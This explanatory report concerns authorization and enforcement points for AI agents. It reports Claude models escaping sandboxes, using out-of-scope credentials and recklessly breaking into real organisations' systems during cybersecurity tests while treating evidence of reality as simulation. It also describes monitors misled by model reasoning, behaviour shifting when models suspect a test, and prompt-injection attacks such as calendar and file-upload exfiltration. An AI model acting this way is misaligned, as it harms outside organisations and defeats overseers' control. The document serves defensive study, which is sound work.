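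These cases are hard to turn into a rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts, or records of what models read and did. The scan found four cases in which Claude broke into outside systems, three of which the company had disclosed in July. The full 481 million is too large a denominator, because the first stage of the scan passed on only 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access. A rate would have to be based on the number of those in which Claude had both an obstacle and a way around it, which nobody knows.

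### Leaving the sandbox

In November 2026, Anthropic published results from tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment that agents aren't supposed to reach beyond. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which an agent could solve only by leaving the sandbox. The table shows how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

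| Model | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

This is a large improvement in ten weeks, the time between Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1 at the start of September and its release of Mythos 5.2. The scenarios were also harsh, because an agent usually had to fail the task to respect the boundary. The rate is probably lower in ordinary work, where most tasks have a permitted solution.

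However, suspicions of being in a test appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. The model may act more carefully when it treats a task as a likely test, in which case 3.1% is too low.

In an earlier report that Willison quotes, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had remarked so often that it was in a test that Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations. Haiku 4.5 later sent the false police tip.

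An agent that thinks its surroundings are fake may take risks it would otherwise avoid. In the cases Anthropic disclosed in July, evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation. Similarly, ToolPrivBench's simulated personnel database contains no real employees, and a model that notices this has less reason to protect the data. The benchmark's errors are also scripted to disappear on a second attempt, while real errors may last all day or never go away.

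### Whether restraint can replace limits

The sandbox results suggest that training can make agents much more restrained, and Yang and colleagues' experiment suggests that it can do so with little loss of general ability. If this continues, access limits will arguably matter less. An employer gives a trusted accountant access to the company's bank account without listing every permitted payment, and perhaps a well-trained agent will deserve similar trust.

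The trouble is that agents do a great deal of work, so even a low rate can produce many cases. Let *p* be the chance that an agent uses forbidden access when it meets an obstacle that such access would remove. If it meets *n* such obstacles and each is independent, the chance of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 3.1%, the chance of at least one violation reaches about 50% after 22 obstacles. After 100 obstacles it is about 96%, and the company should expect about three violations, compared with 39 if *p* is 39%. The model with the lower *p* is clearly preferable, but someone still has to ask what the agent could do in those three cases.

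The real rate may be far below 3.1%, since the figure comes from a test that gave agents a strong reason to break the rules. But even at 0.1%, agents that met 10,000 such obstacles would break the rules about ten times. The cases may also not be independent, since a thousand copies of one model that meet the same obstacle at once may all find the same way around it.

The expected damage is roughly

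number of obstacles × rate of violations × average damage per violation

Training lowers the share of obstacles that lead an agent to commit a violation, and access limits lower the damage each violation does. But a company that trusts a new model may give it more jobs and more valuable credentials. If the violation rate falls to a twelfth of its earlier level, but the agent meets four times as many obstacles and each violation does three times as much damage, the expected total damage stays the same.

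An agent's restraint also depends on its model. In ToolPrivBench, Qwen3-8B's over-privileged rate was more than six times GPT-5.2's, so a company that switched from GPT-5.2 to Qwen3-8B to save money would have raised its rate without changing any permissions. Neither ToolPrivBench nor FORTIS included an attacker, so a good score on either doesn't show that an agent would stay restrained after a prompt injection.

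Anthropic's assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour has not improved with every model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rated that risk as "low rather than very low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

The case for hard limits is much stronger than the case for relying on a model's restraint when an agent has access it could use to do lasting damage, such as the right to delete a production database. When the agent can only edit a draft or read public files, the model's restraint may be enough protection, and further limits may not be worth the interruptions.

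An agent's restraint is most useful where its access can't be limited narrowly enough. With a classic GitHub token, for example, a private project's code is safe only if the agent leaves it alone.

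## Where limits are enforced

If an agent doesn't restrain itself, another component has to check its actions and be able to refuse them. This component is called an enforcement point. A company can put one almost anywhere between the model and the resource, and its position affects what information it has and how easily the agent can get around it.

### Three requirements from 1972

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Its defences mostly kept outsiders away from the machines, which was no help against a hostile user who had permission to log in and run programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed checking every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The component that makes this check has to meet three requirements:

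- Nobody can tamper with it. If a program can alter the check, the check protects nothing.
- It always runs. If the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It is small enough to test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell operating system. The hardware kept each user's program in its own area of memory, but programs called the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check switched off. Treating the whole operating system as the enforcement point would not have met the requirements either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and testers had already broken into it.

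A language model does badly on all three requirements. Outsiders can influence its judgement through the text it reads, nothing makes it consider a rule before every action, and nobody can test it completely.

### From the prompt to the resource

The table starts with the limit closest to the model and works outwards.

| Where the limit sits | Information it can use | Information it usually lacks | If the model is mistaken or hijacked |
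|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Everything the model has read | Whether the prompt describes the surroundings correctly | The limit may fail, because the model has to apply it |
| Program running the model | The user's request, earlier results and each tool call | Actions that don't go through this program | It can refuse the call, unless the agent has another route |
| Tool server | The tool, its inputs and the token | The user's request and the origin of the inputs | It refuses forbidden inputs but accepts a permitted call made for a bad reason |
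| Credential issuer | Who wants access, to what and for how long | What the holder does with the credential | The agent can misuse the credential within its scope until it expires |
| Operating-system sandbox | Files, programs and connections on one computer | What a request means to an outside service | The agent can damage what is inside and whatever its connections reach |
| Network | The destination, and sometimes the contents | The reason for a request | The agent can't reach blocked destinations but can misuse allowed ones |
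| Resource | The operation, the credential and the resource's current state | The user's task and the agents involved | It refuses whatever the credential doesn't permit, whichever route the request took |

Surapani and colleagues describe a general tradeoff in which an enforcement point closer to the resource and further from the model is harder to bypass but has less information about the task.

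#### The prompt

Limits in the prompt or in the model's training make a prohibited action less likely, but not impossible. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts on one benchmark, and in 5% to 6% of cases when they could adapt their attack over 100 attempts.

These defences are much weaker when a harmful instruction seems to come from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits outside the model could have prevented this, such as keeping the credentials where the agent can't read them.

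#### The program running the model

This program has the user's request and the earlier results, so it is well placed to enforce policies like Progent's and to run defences that track where data came from. It can also pause to ask for approval, but the pause may not stop everything the user expects it to.

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used software frameworks for building agents. Five let an agent ask for approval before an action, but in all five, another action in the same step could go ahead while the first was waiting. For example, an agent might ask permission to refund a customer and, in the same step, email the customer that the refund is on its way. The user can still refuse the refund, but the customer already has the email.

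With real models running on unmodified frameworks, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs, including every run in which the model planned its actions this way. In more natural tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the problem didn't appear, though a prompt injection could still cause it. Khan also found that cancelling a run didn't always stop an action already under way, and that some actions ran twice when a paused run resumed.

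Khan's solution is a gate outside the framework that holds every action while an approval is pending. It blocked all the failures found in the tests and added about a millisecond per change. It works only if every action goes through it.

#### The tool server and the credential issuer

A tool server is a good place to enforce rules that don't depend on the task, such as a ban on sending email outside the company. A company can inspect a server that runs on its own computers and keep it at a known version, but the operator of a remote server can change what its tools do after the company has approved them.

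The credential issuer makes its decision before the agent acts, so it isn't involved when the agent uses the token. It also can't control other credentials the agent finds.

#### The sandbox and the network

Anthropic's coding agent can run commands in a sandbox that prevents them from writing outside the project folder. A proxy outside the sandbox restricts which websites those commands can contact (Anthropic). These limits hold whatever commands the model issues, so users have fewer actions to approve. Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%.

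A sandbox can stop a command that would erase the computer's disk, but Surapani and colleagues note that it can't determine whether the user's task allows sending an email. Isolating an agent also makes it harder to supervise. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Companies' security software couldn't monitor activity inside it, so administrators had to rely on logs retrieved afterwards.

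Network limits can also allow more than they seem to. Cowork had to contact Anthropic's API, so its proxy allowed requests to that address. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload the user's files there with an attacker's key, which put them in the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy had checked only the destination, but it now also checks that each request carries the session token issued to Cowork's virtual machine.

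Anthropic concludes that allowing a web address grants access to everything a program can do there. It also notes that the proxy it wrote itself failed, while the established isolation software worked.

For agents that use a web browser, limits can work better on the network than on the browser's controls. A rule about mouse clicks makes little sense, because the same click can open a menu or delete an account. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which checks the messages the browser sends to the website, because these show more clearly what the click will do.

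#### The resource

A check at the resource itself is the hardest to bypass because every request must reach the resource. Machine interlocks have the same advantage. But the resource generally accepts any request the credential permits, as Railway's API did when it deleted PocketOS's database.

### One refused email, checked in two places

Surapani and colleagues trace an attack on a calendar assistant. A user asks it to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. Suppose the enforcement point is in the program running the model and keeps track of where each piece of text came from:

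1. The user's request gives the assistant permission to read this week's calendar, but not to send anything.
2. The assistant reads the calendar. The program allows this and labels the invitations as untrusted.
3. The assistant tries to look up the user's salary. The program refuses, because the personnel system is outside the task and the idea came from untrusted text.
4. The assistant tries to email the outside address. The program refuses this too, because the user never gave it permission to send email.
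5. The program records both refusals. The user can confirm the decision about the email, approve it once or narrow the assistant's access.

The program doesn't have to recognise the invitation as an attack, because both actions fall outside what the user delegated.

Suppose the only enforcement point is a gateway in front of the email service. It receives a valid token and a message to an outside address, but nothing that shows the user only wanted a summary, so it must either refuse all outside email or let this message through.

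Two of the three reference configurations that Surapani and colleagues examine would have this problem. One is an MCP tool server with OAuth in a single organisation, which checks each request's token and scope but not its inputs or the steps that led to it. The other is Amazon Bedrock Agents, a commercial platform that checks every call against the permissions of the agent's role. If the token or role allows sending email, either system would probably let the message through.

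The gateway is still useful because it can check requests that bypass the program running the model, so Surapani and colleagues recommend several layers. The gateway would also stop this email if the assistant's token only allowed reading the calendar.

### Requirements that current systems don't meet

Surapani and colleagues propose seven requirements for agent authorization and rate the three configurations against them. In the third configuration, one company's agent gives part of a job to another company's agent.

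| Requirement | MCP with OAuth | Amazon Bedrock Agents | Agents of two companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action is traceable through a verified chain to a person | Partial | Substantial | None |
| Delegation specifies what the agent may do and for what purpose | Substantial | Partial | None |
| Access can only get narrower at each handover | None | None | None |
| The task limits how much information the agent may combine | None | None | None |
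| Access ends on time and the user can withdraw it | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| An independent component can refuse each action | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Records resist tampering and identify the person responsible | Partial | Substantial | None |

None of the configurations guarantees that access gets narrower at each handover. This is mainly an adoption problem, because macaroons already provide that guarantee. On Bedrock, an agent calls another agent with the permissions of its role, not with a narrower version of what the user delegated.

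A limit on combining information is harder to enforce. Surapani and colleagues reviewed ten families of mechanisms, and none enforced such a limit more than partially. Parkinson and colleagues propose a budget that limits how much an agent can read, but it wouldn't detect that two harmless-looking files together reveal a patient's identity.

The ratings come from documentation, not from tests of running systems, and the third configuration is hypothetical. Important gaps can remain even where the rating is "substantial". For example, Bedrock records the role that made each call but not the person the agent was working for.

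### The July 2026 incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then looked for similar cases in its own cybersecurity tests and published the results nine days later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

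In these tests, Claude had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. Claude was told in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environments.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. They affected three organisations.

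| Model | Runs | What happened | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It obtained credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's data | It recognised that the company was real but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's systems | It concluded that it was still in a simulation |
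| Internal research model | 1 | It broke into a company's online application | It eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The sentence about internet access only described a limit that the network was supposed to enforce, and nobody had checked that it did. The sentence may even have made the behaviour worse, because it gave Claude a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks Claude might have acted differently if the prompt had stated that Claude had internet access. The prompt also didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

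In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to do the following:

- Verify before each evaluation that the sandbox is closed. By default, its only outside connection should be to the model's own API.
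- State which targets and actions are allowed, and phrase the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains a valid instruction even if someone has left the connection open.
- Confirm that the task has a solution, since an agent that can't finish a task often looks for other ways to do it.
- Monitor each run live, and end it and alert a person if the model goes beyond the permitted scope.

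For its internal tests, Anthropic also built a classifier that detects escape attempts or unexpected internet access and blocks the action before it runs.

### Anthropic's reassessment

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, partly because the models' written reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. In September, after further experiments, Anthropic concluded that the models had also behaved in misaligned ways. They had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and had pursued their task recklessly.

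The evidence was strongest for Mythos 5. When other copies of the model saw individual results from the run without the surrounding text, they were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. Researchers also restarted the run from various points with clearer signs that the environment was real, but this had little effect on the model's actions until the signs were unambiguous.

The experiments also cast doubt on a hopeful sign from July, that the most recent model had stopped its attack by itself. When researchers reran parts of its test, the model usually continued, so it may have stopped by chance.

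The first review missed a set of runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident from January 2026 involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that Anthropic hired METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, to investigate for an initial eight weeks.

The open connection was an operational failure that made the intrusions possible, and Anthropic believes they would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. The models' misalignment, in the form of recklessness, helps explain why they used the connection as they did. Fixing only the connection would not change that behaviour, so the models could act the same way if they found another gap. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time,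 and two newer models still did so about 30% of the time.

The investigation also found that some of Anthropic's monitors, which read a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor fails Anderson's first requirement, that it be tamper-proof, if the model it checks can prevent an alarm through its reasoning. Anthropic's new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The auto mode classifier, which doesn't receive the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three main incidents.

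### Looking for routes that nobody listed

An enforcement point can block only the actions that reach it. To guarantee that an agent can't make a payment, for example, a company has to know every way the agent could make one, including ways the company never meant to provide.

These routes are easy to miscount. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating system that checks agents' actions at its core, and withdraws an earlier claim that the system covered all 123 routes. A new count found 59 routes, of which the system checked 43. The gaps included six ways for ordinary programs to call the operating system without a check. The system did cover all the tools and functions it officially offered to agents, so testing only those can be misleading.

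Different tools can also produce the same effect. An agent that can't use a "delete file" tool may be able to overwrite the file from a command line. *Metis* (2026) therefore argues that an enforcement point should come with a statement of which routes it covers.

Some gaps result from a deliberate choice to save time. According to Surapani and colleagues, a detailed check of an agent's task and data can take tens to hundreds of milliseconds, and this delay adds up over hundreds of tool calls. Developers may therefore skip the check for actions that seem minor or reuse an old decision after circumstances have changed, and an attacker can exploit either shortcut.

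Companies often begin by running an enforcement point in a mode that logs what it would refuse but blocks nothing. *ZeroGate* (2026) recommends this mode for finding missing connections and mistaken rules, but warns that it can't show that the enforcement point would stop anything. A company has to try to bypass the enforcement point before relying on it.

| Test | Gap it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Contact the service directly with the agent's own credentials | The agent doesn't need to go through the enforcement point |
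| Switch off the enforcement point and try a protected action | Actions go ahead when the check is unavailable |
| Repeat the action through a retry, a background program and a command line | Only the usual route has a check |
| Try to cause the same effect with a different tool | The rule covers a tool's name but not its effect |
| Ask the model to escape from its sandbox | There is a route that the engineers didn't think of |

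The first two tests come directly from *ZeroGate*. Someone at PocketOS could have tried to delete an unimportant volume with each token on the agent's computer, and would have found that one worked.

Anthropic recommends the last test to its evaluation partners, with close supervision, no internet access and ideally a second sandbox around the first. If the model gets out, it must stop and report it. A capable model is a good tester because it may try things that people overlook, but it may not try as hard as it would during a real task if it recognises the test.

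*ZeroGate* accepts that a company may need an emergency route around the check, as long as using it requires separate authorization and leaves a record. A system that quietly lets an action through after several failed attempts is much more dangerous, because an agent can find that route just by retrying.

Anderson warned in 1972 that a system's security is still unknown after a team of testers fails to break into it, because another team might have succeeded. A company can reduce its dependence on such tests by blocking everything it hasn't explicitly allowed. Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, so an overlooked program can't contact the internet until someone permits it. This protects against routes that nobody thought to block, but not against a flaw in the blocking mechanism itself, like the one OpenAI's models found.

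The list of routes also changes whenever an agent gains a tool or installs software. A coding agent that installs a package can then do whatever the package can do. Surapani and colleagues suggest tying an agent's credentials to a record of its current model, instructions, tools and memory, so that any change invalidates the credentials until someone reauthorises the agent. This could mean a great many approval requests for an agent that installs packages several times a day.
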